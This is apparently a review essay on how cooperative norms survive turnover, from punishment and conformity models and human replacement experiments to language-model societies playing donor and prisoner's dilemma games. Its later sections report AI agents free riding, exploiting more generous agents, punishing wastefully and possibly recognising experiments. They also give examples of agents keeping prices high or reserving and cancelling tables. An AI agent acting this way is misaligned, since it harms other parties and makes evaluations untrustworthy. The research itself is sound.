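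A different base model brings a different prior, so the norm starts to move towards a new resting share on the day of the switch. If assistants run on several base models, those with strong priors can pull the norm away from the average of all the priors. Navarro and colleagues simulated chains in which half of the learners had a strong bias against a grammatical rule and half had a weak bias in favour of it. On average, the learners' priors implied that 38% of sentences would follow the rule, but only 27% did, because the learners with the weak bias adjusted to what they saw and the others hardly did. So if half of the company's assistants moved to a model with a strong bias towards sending everything immediately, the other half would probably drift towards doing the same.

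### Punishment can stabilise almost any rule

Punishment can sustain a norm even when agents lose by following it and are inclined to do otherwise. If an assistant loses 2 points a day by holding jobs back, and each assistant that punishes takes 0.1 points a day from every offender, 21 punishers are enough to make holding back worthwhile. The benefit to others doesn't enter this calculation, so the same 21 punishers could enforce a rule that helps nobody. Boyd and Richerson made this point in their 1992 paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups".

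*The dynamics of costly social norms* (Jindani and Young, 2023) gives duelling and footbinding as examples of harmful norms that social pressure sustained for a long time. Many American states had already outlawed duelling when Aaron Burr and Alexander Hamilton fought in 1804.

Punishing defectors leaves agents worse off than second-order free riders, which cooperate but don't punish. To solve this problem, Boyd and Richerson proposed a strategy that also punishes agents for failing to punish, much like the recursive rule of Chassang's norm enforcers. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and Boyd proposed a solution that needs only a weak tendency to copy the most common behavior. Suppose that agents break each rule by mistake 1% of the time. An agent then has reason to punish a defector in about 1% of its encounters, and to punish another agent for not punishing in about 0.01%. Agents therefore lose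 a hundredth as much from enforcement at each successive level, while their tendency to copy the majority stays equally strong. At some level, this tendency outweighs the loss. Enforcement at that level then makes it worthwhile to enforce the rule below, and so on down to cooperation.

A short formula shows when conformity is strong enough. If newcomers copy punishers a share *s* less often than other agents because punishing is costly, and *s* is small, the share of punishers changes per generation by about

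*x*(1 − *x*)[*D*(2*x* − 1) − *s*].

With 90% punishers and *D* = 0.05, punishment spreads as long as *s* is below 4%. But if punishers are in the minority, conformity works against them too, so the argument explains how punishment lasts but not how it begins. It also leaves out copying errors. To withstand a 5% loss per generation from such errors, *D* had to be about 0.4, eight times as large. Weak conformity can therefore sustain punishment that is rarely needed only if agents accurately copy the rule to punish.

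Conformity seems to sustain cooperation less reliably without punishment. In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, simulated groups evolved to cooperate while competing with each other, then played 40 more rounds of a public goods game. Groups that relied on conformity were not inherently stable, unlike those that punished.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) tested Boyd and Richerson's model with language models in a game where diners share a restaurant bill. Explicit punishment again led to cooperative norms, even when the initial mix of strategies varied. By contrast, *A norm about harvest division* (2025) found that Derung farmers in China follow a rule for dividing harvests mainly because they want to follow tradition, rather than because others enforce it.

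### Competition between groups

If punishment can stabilise any rule, something else must explain why so many norms are useful to the groups that have them. One explanation is cultural group selection, in which groups with better norms defeat or absorb other groups, or attract imitators from them. This requires groups to differ. Conformity helps by making members of a group more alike and separate groups less alike, as *Cultural group selection and the design of REDD+* explains in a discussion of forest conservation.

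Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson simulated this process in 2003. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff in every round, however few defectors there are. Punishing defectors lowers it further, but by very little once defection is rare, so selection within the group works only weakly against punishing. Occasional contests between groups can then be enough to preserve it. In the simulations, contests combined with punishment sustained cooperation in much larger groups than contests alone.

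One objection is that migration removes the differences between groups that group selection depends on. If two equally large teams exchange 10% of their members each generation and newcomers copy at random within their new team, the difference between the teams shrinks to 17% of its original size after eight generations. Conformity slows this down. Suppose each member of a team copies the majority of three randomly chosen members, and a share *m* of the team is then replaced by newcomers without the norm. If a share *x* of the team follows the norm in one generation, (1 − *m*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³) follows it in the next. At *m* = 10%, a norm that everyone follows at first settles at 83%, but it collapses if *m* exceeds 1/9. The company's turnover of 30% per quarter would be far above this limit if the new assistants brought habits from elsewhere and ignored what their predecessors had left.

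Group selection may also be too slow. Suppose that in each generation, 5% of groups compare themselves with another group chosen at random and adopt its norm if that group is doing better. A beneficial norm would then take about ninety generations to spread from 10% of groups to 90%. If cooperation broke down in more than 5% of the cooperative groups per generation, the norm would eventually disappear from every group. Boyd and his coauthors' mechanism eases this problem by making breakdowns rarer, but it doesn't make the comparisons more frequent.

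Both objections are weaker for software. A company can copy the prompts and records of its best team to every other team in an afternoon, and can keep out assistants with other habits. It would then select for whatever makes a team successful, which may include harming outsiders, as the sales agents do by keeping prices high.

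## Experiments with people who are replaced in turn

Every model so far assumes something about what newcomers copy, expect or know. Experimenters can test such assumptions by replacing members of a group. They set the rate of turnover and decide what newcomers learn about the past, which they could hardly do in a real company. In most of these experiments people play for money, so cooperating costs them some of it.

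### How long an arbitrary norm lasts

In a dark room, a fixed point of light seems to move, and people who estimate how far it moved are easily swayed by each other's answers. In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used this illusion in an experiment with groups of two to four people, including up to three actors. The actors reported movements of 15 to 16 inches, while people judging alone reported about 4. After each series of estimates, a newcomer replaced one member, until no actors remained. The exaggeration lasted for several generations after the last actor left, but it shrank steadily towards the usual level. *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (MacNeil and Sherif, 1976) reports that starting with more actors had little clear effect.

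MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm had been too far-fetched and too narrow, so they tried two others. Each group had four members, at first three actors and one high-school student. One member was replaced in each generation, a turnover of 25%. The actors' estimates centred on 12 inches in some groups and on 18 in others. In the first generation without actors, 91% of estimates were within the range of the 12-inch norm, and seven generations later 27% still were. For the 18-inch norm, the share fell from 63% to 5% within three generations.

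In the 12-inch groups, the average estimate moved about 12% of the remaining distance towards the usual level per generation, close to the 10% assumed earlier for assistants that gradually stop holding jobs back. The 18-inch groups moved almost twice as fast. By the third generation without actors, both kinds of group had reached an average of about 10.5 inches. One generation later, the 18-inch groups were at 8.2 inches and the 12-inch groups at 9.9. In the simple copying models, a norm's future depends only on its present level, so both kinds of group should have continued alike. Perhaps members who have watched a norm decline expect it to decline further. With only two groups per condition, the difference may also be due to chance.

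Karl Weick and David Gilfillan found in 1971 that some arbitrary rules don't decay. Members of three-person groups had to name numbers that added up to a target without talking to each other, and the experimenters gave each group a procedure for doing so. As MacNeil and Sherif recount, groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy procedure kept it for all eleven generations, although others would have been just as easy. The complicated procedures disappeared even though the experimenters explained the group's original procedure to every newcomer. Giving every new agent the original prompt may likewise fail to preserve a rule that agents find awkward to follow.

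### What predecessors pass on

None of these participants lost money by following the norm. In *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games*, Schotter and Sopher (2000) studied a convention that gave one side more than the other. Two students each chose between two options and earned nothing unless their choices matched. If they matched on one option, the first player earned $6 and the second $2, and the other option reversed these amounts. Both left after a single round, and each gave private advice to a successor in the same role and later received half as much as that successor earned. Successors could also look up all earlier outcomes.

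The chain ran for 81 generations, and the players' choices matched in 47 of them. At first most pairs followed the convention that favoured the second player, once for nine generations in a row. After the first 24 generations, the convention appeared in only four of the next 42, and then in ten of the last 15.

Schotter and Sopher counted 30 occasions on which a new pair took over from one that had followed this convention. Nineteen of the new pairs continued it. In the other eleven, the first player, who would have received the smaller share under the convention, switched. Three of these players followed advice to switch, and eight ignored advice to stay.

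First players had little to gain by breaking the convention. A first player who kept to it could expect $2 plus half of a successor's $2, or $3 in total. One who broke it earned nothing directly if the partner kept to it, and at most $3 from a successor, half of the successor's $6. But first players tended to overestimate the chance that the second player would give way. In 55 of the 81 generations, they thought this likely enough to make insisting on the better option worthwhile. So the argument that newcomers have their own reason to adopt an existing convention is weaker when the convention treats them badly, because each newcomer may test it again.

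From generation 52, Schotter and Sopher also ran two separate chains with less information. Pairs that received advice but saw only the previous generation's outcome matched in 39 of 80 generations (49%). Pairs that saw the whole history but received no advice matched in 19 of 66 (29%), less than the 37.5% expected if each player had independently chosen their preferred option with a probability of three quarters. The higher rate with advice is surprising, since the advisers knew hardly anything that their successors couldn't look up. However, each condition had only one chain, in which every generation influenced the next, so the evidence is weaker than the number of generations suggests.

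Advice had less uniform effects when cooperation cost players money. *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice* (Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra, 2006) reports a public goods game with 317 students in New Zealand, the United States and India. Groups of five played ten rounds. In each round, everyone received ten tokens, worth five US cents each, and decided how many to put into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. Five new people then replaced the group. Most chains lasted three to five generations, and advisers again received half of what their successors earned.

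Some newcomers read only their own predecessor's advice. Others received a sheet with the advice of all five predecessors, and in a third version the experimenter also read this sheet aloud. The table shows contributions as a share of the tokens people had:

| Advice | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Last round, all generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private** | 48% | 58% | 55% | 24% |
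| **Shared sheet** | 38% | 31% | 15% | 9% |
| **Shared sheet, read aloud** | 63% | 75% | 70% | 46% |

Groups without advice contributed 50% on average and 36% in the last round, so only advice read aloud led to higher contributions than no advice. The paper also gives an overall average of 37.5% for the shared sheet. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures by generation, but it too is below the average without advice.

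Chaudhuri and colleagues tested whether reading advice aloud matters when everyone already has a copy. They gave the same five pieces of advice to eight more groups. The four groups that heard it read aloud contributed 64.5%, and the four that only read it contributed 51.5%. About half of the participants whose expectations the researchers measured were conditional cooperators, who contribute roughly what they expect from others. Conditional cooperators gain confidence from knowing that everyone has heard the same appeal.

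The rest of the difference built up over the generations. Where the experimenter read the advice aloud, the average first contribution that people recommended rose from 8.4 tokens to 9.3 by the third generation. Where people read the advice silently from a sheet, it fell from 7 to 3.4. A group that did badly warned its successors, who then contributed less and left even gloomier advice. This process can amplify bad luck as well as a small initial difference. Only two chains used the silent sheet, so their sharp decline may be weak evidence about written advice in general.

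In all three versions, people recommended contributing more than they had just contributed themselves. The third generation of groups that heard advice read aloud recommended 9.3 tokens, while last-round contributions in that version averaged 4.6. A successor would learn a weaker norm from the final rounds of a log than from the advice. *Breeding Cooperation* (2015) found that cooperative advice raised the next generation's contributions and made its members' messages to each other more cooperative.

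These results suggest that a rule that all the company's assistants read, and know the others have read, would work better than hand-over notes from each assistant to its successor. The experiments were on people, so they don't show whether language models respond to common knowledge in the same way.

### When newcomers know nothing

Contributions usually fall as a public goods game goes on, and replacing everyone at once starts the game over. Gradual replacement might slow the decline by bringing in generous newcomers, or the newcomers might quickly pick up the older members' selfishness.

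Duffy and Lafky (2015) compared the two arrangements in *Birth, death and public good provision*. In the fixed groups, four people played twelve rounds together. In the changing groups, a newcomer replaced one of the four every three rounds, so fifteen people passed through each group in 36 rounds. Most of them stayed for twelve rounds. Newcomers knew how the turnover worked but learned nothing about earlier contributions. The 152 students formed eight groups of each kind. Each student received the earnings from one randomly chosen round, which were $16 if all four contributed everything and $10 if nobody contributed.

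Contributions fell less over each person's stay in the changing groups than in the fixed groups, and people in the changing groups gave significantly more in their last round. Turnover helped even though purely selfish players would have contributed nothing in either arrangement and newcomers lacked the records that, in theory, overlapping generations need to sustain cooperation.

Duffy and Lafky point out that in a changing group, a person in their last round still plays with others who can benefit from cooperation in later rounds. Newcomers also arrived with fresh expectations, as their forecasts of the group's first contributions were no lower late in the session than at the start. As in the copying models, each newcomer pulled the group back towards people's default behaviour, which was fairly cooperative.

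Ignorant newcomers did much more harm in a game where everyone depends on the least cooperative member. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, let people choose an effort from 1 to 7. Each earned 90 cents if all chose 7 and 30 cents if all chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another chose 1 lost 30 cents. Nobody gains by choosing less when all the others choose 7, so players have no temptation to defect, but they need to trust the others to choose 7 too.

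Suppose a player considers only 7 and 1. Choosing 7 is worthwhile if the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least one half. A single partner must therefore choose 7 with a probability of at least 50%. With eleven others choosing independently, each must do so with a probability of at least about 94%. Earlier experiments fit this pattern. In 32 of 37 pairs, both players were choosing 7 by the fifth round, while in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, at least one person was choosing 1.

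Weber started with pairs and added people until there were twelve, over 22 rounds. Everyone knew in advance when newcomers would join. When newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, several groups of twelve kept their lowest choice above 1, and some kept everyone at 7, although coordination eventually collapsed in many. When newcomers hadn't seen the earlier results, every group ended up with a lowest choice of 1, as did all five groups that started with twelve people. Seeing the history informed the newcomers and also gave older members a reason to expect them to choose 7.

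Nobody left Weber's groups, so even the largest still contained its founders. A company where newcomers also replace founders would have to rely more on its written history. The rate of entry also mattered in a public goods experiment by Ranehill and her coauthors, where groups that grew slowly cooperated more than groups that grew fast, and their old and new members both earned more.

### When only successors benefit

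Contributors to a public goods game share the pot they fill, but people who protect a fishery or the climate may get nothing in return, because the benefits go to those who come later. Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues studied this problem with a game in *Cooperating with the Future* (2014). Five people could each take up to 20 units from a pool of 100. If they took at most 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next generation of five. Otherwise, all later generations got nothing.

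When people decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, mainly because a minority took far more than its share. If four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60, which is enough to destroy the pool. The other four can save it only by taking less to make up for the fifth.

Groups that voted on how much to take consistently preserved the pool, but only when the vote bound every member. Each member proposed an amount and everyone received the median, so two greedy members out of five couldn't push the amount above the highest proposal from the other three. Voting also reassured people who were willing to take less only if others did.

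A binding limit on every assistant would protect a shared allowance in the same way, whatever the newest assistants wanted to do. However, it needs somebody who can enforce it and a majority that wants to leave something for others. If most of a new generation preferred to take everything, voting would exhaust the allowance.

### Groups with an AI member

If software gradually takes over people's places in a group, the remaining people may stop cooperating only because they know that some members are machines. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested part of this idea in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. Groups of three people and one simple program played ten rounds of a public goods game. Participants saw the program labelled as either a human or an AI. The program always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

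The label made almost no difference to contributions among the 236 participants analyzed. Under both labels, contributions started at 40 to 50 of 100 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, and the data ruled out an average difference of more than 5 tokens.

Participants then played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with what they believed was another member of their group. Those who had contributed more, or whose groups had contributed more, were more likely to cooperate, again regardless of the label. Mutzner and colleagues interpret this as a norm that persisted beyond the first game. But the experimenters did not assign people to groups with high or low contributions, so the result could also mean that some people are more cooperative than others in any game.

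Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the program had done. Even a program that contributed nothing had no clear effect on them compared with one that contributed everything, so it isn't surprising that the AI label had no clear effect either. People might react differently if they could see the AI member's choices, or if most members were AI systems. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. In the experiment they ran themselves, nobody left or joined a group, so it shows only that an AI label need not undermine cooperation in a stable, mostly human group.

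### Short lives, small stakes and borrowed norms

Most of the experiments cover few generations. Schotter and Sopher's ran for 81, but each generation played only one round. Most of the public goods chains ended after three to five generations, too early to show whether contributions would have stayed high when advice was read aloud. Chaudhuri's participants earned only about $14 on average, and people might be less generous with larger sums. Advisers also had an unusually strong incentive to write helpful advice, because they received half of what their successors earned. A retired AI model would not have this incentive unless its developers created it.

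People also bring norms from outside the experiment. In Chaudhuri's groups without advice, members contributed 63% of their tokens in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's choice. So each new generation brought some cooperation that the experiment hadn't produced. Assistants that all run on one model might not include a generous minority that does the same.

The experimenters also replaced people on a schedule, regardless of their earnings, so defectors left no more successors than cooperators did. These studies therefore test how norms pass from one generation to the next without selection based on earnings. They cannot show whether cooperative advice would survive if newcomers copied whoever had earned the most.

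## Language-model societies that hand strategies to the next generation

In the experiments with people, participants who earned more did not leave more successors than the rest. Researchers can easily add selection by earnings to experiments with language models, because a strategy can be a sentence that a program passes on to the next agent. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, set out a method that later studies have built on or criticised. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

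### Ten generations of the donor game

Each society has twelve agents that run on the same model. An agent starts with 10 units and alternates between donor and recipient for twelve rounds, without knowing how many rounds there will be. The donor chooses what share of its units to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The paper says that no two agents meet twice, which is impossible with twelve rounds and eleven possible partners. But donors see no history of their own dealings with a partner, so they can hardly repay a favour directly.

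A donor sees a short record of earlier donations. If it meets agent A in round 4, it reads what share A gave to B in round 3, what B gave to C in round 2 and what C gave to D in round 1. Each agent writes its strategy as a single sentence before the game starts. Afterwards the six richest agents survive and the other half are replaced. The six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to modify this advice into their own strategies. Because recipients in the last round have an advantage, each generation plays the game twice with the roles swapped. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times per model.

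Six agents survive whether the average score is 30 or 3,000, so a generous society has no more survivors than a stingy one. Generosity can spread through selection only if generous agents score higher than the others in their own society.

Scores exaggerate differences in generosity because the gifts grow like compound interest. If every donor gives 20% of what it has, agents finish with 37 units on average. The average rises to about 390 if donors give 50%, about 5,400 if they give 80%, and 30,720 if they give everything.

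Claude agents reached roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units and Gemini agents a few hundred, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an interview with both researchers. GPT-4o agents never averaged more than 40. Only Claude's average score rose over the generations. GPT-4o's fell in all five runs, and several Gemini runs improved for a while, then fell sharply. In each model's best run, the average share donors gave rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

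Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. First-generation donors gave 44% and 47% on average in those two, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society which starts below some threshold will inevitably end in mutual defection. Such thresholds are common in the theory, but five runs are weak evidence for one. If the starting level made no difference, the two failures would still have the two lowest starts one time in ten. The paper's supplement charts ten more Claude runs but doesn't give the starting levels needed to test the idea. A Claude run cost about $10 and a Gemini run 9 cents, so money was not much of an obstacle to running more.

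### What the strategies turned into

The table paraphrases the strategies of two randomly chosen Claude agents, one from the first generation and one from the tenth. A, B and C are the agents in the record, and A is the current recipient.

| | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **First round** | Give 40% | Give 62% |
| **Later rounds** | Give the average of what A, B and C gave | Weight A's gift at 76%, B's at 19% and C's at 5%, then add 19 points |
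| **Limits** | 10% to 70% | 28% to 89% |
| **If A gave less than 24%** | No special rule | Give 47% minus A's shortfall below 24%, but at least 25% |
| **Adjustments** | None | Add 0.8 points every seven rounds, a random amount of up to 2 points either way, and 7 points near the end |

The newer rule protects cooperation much better. In a society where everyone follows the older rule, donors always give 40%. An agent that gives nothing still receives about 27% in most rounds, and a round-by-round calculation shows it finishing about 30% richer than the others. If everyone follows the newer rule, gifts reach the 89% ceiling by the third round. A free rider then receives 25% in nearly every round and finishes about 44% poorer. (Both calculations leave out the small adjustments in the last row.)

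But the newer rule also has a loophole. Suppose that everyone else gives 89%. An agent that gives only 64% is then due 0.76 × 64 + 0.24 × 89 + 19 = 89%, the most that anyone can receive, so it gets as much as the others while giving less. Selection should push gifts down towards 64%, much as it should push Chassang's farms towards the lowest commitment that their partners accept.

The rule also penalizes agents for punishing ungenerous partners. If A gave 30% to B, and B had given 89%, A receives 63%. If B had given only 10%, A had a good reason to hold back, yet it receives 48%. By contrast, the eight reputation rules that resist all rare strategies let a good agent refuse to help a bad one without losing its standing. This rule is closer to image scoring, which leaves it open to second-order free riders.

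The text's 7 extra points near the end of the game never apply, because the agents never learn when it will end. Selection can't remove a clause that has no effect, just as it can't stop tit-for-tat from drifting into unconditional cooperation when there are no defectors.

GPT-4o's strategies became more cautious. One from the tenth generation starts at 6%, adds 7 points if any donor in the record gave more than 50%, and never gives more than 42%. If every agent follows this rule, no donation is ever large enough to trigger the increase. Gemini's strategies mostly used phrases such as "moderate donation" and "dynamic forgiveness factor" instead of numbers, so each agent has to decide what they mean.

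### Shorter records and paid punishment

When donors could see only A's last gift, Claude's cooperation grew less and Gemini's did not grow at all. This fits the theory that a record must also show how an agent's partner behaved, since otherwise nobody can tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Vallinder and Hughes mention the simpler possibility that donors also learn more from a longer record about how generous the society is in general. Claude's averaging rules would respond to that even if no agent judged anyone. The rule in the table supports this second explanation. Changing the multiplier on gifts from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change the overall pattern.

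In another variant, a donor could instead punish the recipient by giving up some of its own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's average scores rose, and more of its runs showed a large improvement. Gemini's scores fell sharply because its agents punished in 14% of encounters and destroyed much of one another's resources. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65% of encounters, with little effect on their scores.

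Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four of the 7,200 encounters in five runs, counting both games in each generation. That is too few to have disciplined many free riders directly. The possibility of punishment may have changed the strategies that agents wrote, or the five runs may simply have started better, and the published results don't show which.

### Selection or rewriting?

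Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations for Claude's rise: it started out more generous, its generous agents were more likely to survive, or its newcomers tended to write more generous strategies than the ones they read.

A generous start explains little of the difference between models, since Claude's best run began only slightly above Gemini's. It also would not make donors give more in each generation than in the last.

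The evidence for selection is weak. In Claude's best run, the survivors had given more than the discarded agents in six of the ten generations. If each generation were a coin flip, six or more would occur about 38% of the time. In GPT-4o's best run, the survivors had given more in only two generations, which suggests that GPT-4o's free riders often did better than its more generous agents. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect in Claude's run quite weak.

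That leaves rewriting. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and GPT-4o's newcomers were often less generous. A simple sum shows how much this can matter. Let *M* be the average share given by all twelve agents, *S* the average among the six survivors and *N* the average among the six newcomers. If survivors keep giving the same share, the average changes by

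(*S* − *M*) + (*N* − *S*)/2

from one generation to the next. The first term is selection and the second is rewriting. If all agents average 50%, survivors 52% and newcomers 58%, the next generation averages 55%. Selection contributes 2 of the 5 extra points and rewriting contributes 3.

Survivors don't keep giving the same share, because their strategies respond to how other agents behave. A survivor among generous newcomers will give more even if its strategy stays the same. Vallinder and Hughes's data therefore can't show whether selection or rewriting drove the rise. They write that measuring the bias properly would require placing new agents in a fixed population, which they left for later work. Vallinder and Hughes (2025), a shorter version of the paper, mentions only the generous start and the survival of generous agents.

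Researchers can also separate the two by switching selection off. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), with twenty agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and solved arithmetic problems. The agents differed only in their prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. In a market that charged for every token of output, accuracy fell to 10%, because agents with prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" survived.

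In a control condition, the program removed two random agents per round and rewrote the prompts of other random agents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, about half the rise in the market that fined errors. This rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, so it could be due to chance. But it shows how easily a bias in the rewriting could be mistaken for selection. The same control would work in the donor game if survivors were chosen at random and the advice included no scores.

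The answer matters when the model changes. If newcomers' rewriting made Claude's societies cooperative, a successor with different habits could undo the effect within a few generations, however well the old strategies had scored. If selection made them cooperative, the scores and records would matter more than the model that writes the next strategy. The original study can't show this directly, because its newcomers always ran on the same model as their predecessors. Its setup is closer to changing an assistant's prompt than to moving the assistant to a new model.

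### Mixed societies and longer runs

Real populations of agents will also mix models. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Vallinder described an unpublished trial with four agents of each model, where every new generation included two newcomers of each. Scores were only slightly higher than with GPT-4o alone and declined slightly over time. In Vallinder's explanation, the more selfish GPT-4o agents did well at first by exploiting the others, which then became less generous. The design also added two new GPT-4o agents every generation, however badly earlier ones had done. Vallinder expected one or two GPT-4o agents to do poorly in an established Claude society, but had not tested this.

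He had also tried to make the other models more cooperative by changing their prompts. Telling them outright to cooperate worked. Hints, such as a reminder that others may return a favour, made surprisingly little difference. Giving all GPT-4o agents the same agreeable personality made them give much more, but their generosity still didn't grow over generations. Hughes doubts that a general instruction to cooperate would solve the problem in practice, because what counts as cooperative depends on the situation. An assistant told to secure a table for dinner might book several restaurants and cancel all but one, without recognising this as defection.

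Nobody appears to have repeated the donor game with models from 2026. The closest studies use other games and pass strategies on in other ways. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, simulated users copy the strategies that earn their peers the most, and large groups end up mostly selfish.

Evolutionary theory predicts that cooperation comes and goes in cycles, but ten generations are too few to test this. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports on a hundred generations. Fifty GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi that replicated and mutated. Cooperation persisted in every language and every type of network, whereas GPT-4o's societies had steadily lost it in the donor game. This may be because partners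 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma meet again and can retaliate directly.

Cooperation persisted, and it was highest in networks where a few agents had many links and most had few. But it was unstable, swinging widely, in networks where every agent was linked to every other or where all were linked only to one central agent. In those two kinds of network, agents that cooperated more did not reliably earn more.

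Results also varied with the language of the prompts: societies prompted in French were the most volatile, those prompted in Hindi drifted towards defection, and those prompted in English kept a balanced mix of strategies. The model and the game were the same, so either agents played differently in each language or rewriting changed their strategies in different directions. If a company's employees write prompts in several languages, a norm could therefore fade among the agents in one office and last in another.

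### Games that the models already know

*In Search of Machine Normativity* objects that the results follow largely from the payoffs, because Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to maximise their units and also used units to determine which agents survived. But three models with the same payoffs ended up with very different scores, so payoffs alone can't explain the results. Differences in training must account for much of that gap.

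The paper also proposes testing whether a behaviour is really a norm by removing the means by which agents can reward or punish each other and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. In the donor game, this would mean hiding the record entirely, but Vallinder and Hughes only shortened it to one and two entries. If Claude agents kept giving half of their units to strangers without any record, reputation would explain little of their generosity.

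A broader criticism is that the models may recognise the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviewed 576 simulations with language models and found that about 91% failed at least one of six requirements. Agents should differ from each other, interact directly and keep a memory that changes over time. Prompts should not steer them towards a result, they should not be able to tell what the experiment is about, and researchers should compare the results with data from real societies.

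Six recent models could identify a simulation's purpose from its instructions in 65% of cases, compared with 51% for older models in a smaller pilot. More than half of the models failed to recognise the purpose in only 29% of the studies of cooperation, reciprocity and trust with enough information. Rerunning the donor game with better models might therefore give different results partly because those models are more likely to recognise the game.

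The review also repeated five published experiments with stricter designs, and several effects shrank or vanished. In one, agents updated their friendships and enmities after reading a complete list of who liked whom. About 61% of their relationships matched a well-known theory of social balance. When the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34%. None of the five was a cooperation game, so the review doesn't show that Claude's cooperation would also shrink under a stricter design.

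Vallinder and Hughes's experiments would probably fail several of the requirements. Their agents are near-identical copies with little memory, and the prompt states the goal. They concede that they studied only one game and one model per society, and that some models' training data may have included more such games than others'. They still conclude that their experiments refute the claim that all language models can evolve human-like cooperation. One clear failure is enough to refute that claim, and GPT-4o failed five times, although only with the prompts they tried.

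The review mainly criticises claims that simulated societies resemble human ones, whereas much of Vallinder and Hughes's interest is in AI agents themselves. Recognising a game is part of an AI agent's normal behaviour, but the agent may not recognise the same problem when doing real work. A model that cooperates in what looks like a textbook donor game may treat its situation as only a queue of jobs when it shares an allowance with 199 other assistants.

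In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues tried to make memorised solutions less useful by hiding the payoffs. Their agents fish in a lake without knowing exactly how effort turns into catch or how fast the fish population recovers. In each round they can punish others at a loss to themselves, see how a few others have fared, propose a norm in words and vote on the proposals. A run ends when the fish are nearly gone, when the first agent starves or after fifty rounds. The agents may still guess from the fishing scenario what the experiment is about.

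The choice of model again mattered more than the agents' initial beliefs. When fish regrew quickly, societies of DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to fifty rounds, while those of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about thirty. Among smaller models, some societies that began with altruistic beliefs caught so little that an agent starved.

Gupta and colleagues then tested three of the models without social learning (learning from others' success), voting, or both. Societies with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, those with only social learning 17.6, and those with only voting 27.1. The overall average of 21.0 implies about 23 rounds for societies with both, so adding social learning to voting seems to have made societies collapse sooner. Agents may have copied whoever had just caught the most. Voting alone hardly helped GPT-4o societies, which lasted 16.7 rounds, while those of the other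 two models averaged 32.3.

No agent in these societies was replaced, and Gupta and colleagues list population turnover as future work. A newcomer would receive the current norm in the same words as everyone else, which should reduce copying errors, and would vote on the next norm. Voting alone worked best where all agents began with selfish beliefs, with an average of 38 rounds, so a few selfish newcomers would not necessarily ruin the lake as long as the group still voted for restraint.

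## Selection among strategies written by language models

Newcomers in the donor game rewrote the strategies they inherited, so Vallinder and Hughes could not tell how much selection had contributed. One way to isolate selection is to prevent rewriting, as Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A language model wrote a set of strategies once, a model turned them into code, and the simulation then changed only how common each kind of strategy was.

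GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three kinds of prompt, and GPT-4o translated all of them into Python. The default prompt described the game. The second also asked the model to criticise and rewrite its strategy. The third disguised the game as a real situation, such as a negotiation over trade rules.

Writing strategies as code makes much larger simulations affordable. If twelve agents all play each other for 1,000 rounds, they make 132,000 moves before any agent is replaced. Asking a model for every move would be slow and expensive, whereas writing 1,800 strategies for a later study cost $39.90. Developers can also read and test the code before anyone uses it.

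Agents that play through code written before a match can't rethink during it. They respond only to situations the code anticipates, and they can't talk to each other. Code can be less rigid, however. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let models write programs that can read each other's code and adapt over repeated games. Both cooperative and deceptive programs emerged.

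### Twelve agents, two at a time

Willis and his coauthors ran a Moran process with twelve agents and no mutation, which ends when all twelve have the same attitude. A new agent inherits an attitude and draws one of the 25 matching strategies at random for every match. Selection therefore acts on the instruction used to generate the strategies, as if users copied "be aggressive" from each other's prompts. The paper's example run ended after 29 replacements, or about 2.4 per agent, so these runs are too short to show the long cycles that evolutionary theory predicts.

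If attitude did not affect payoffs, each attitude's probability of taking over would equal its initial share of the agents. For aggression, that is 33% when each attitude starts with four agents and 67% when eight of the twelve agents start out aggressive.

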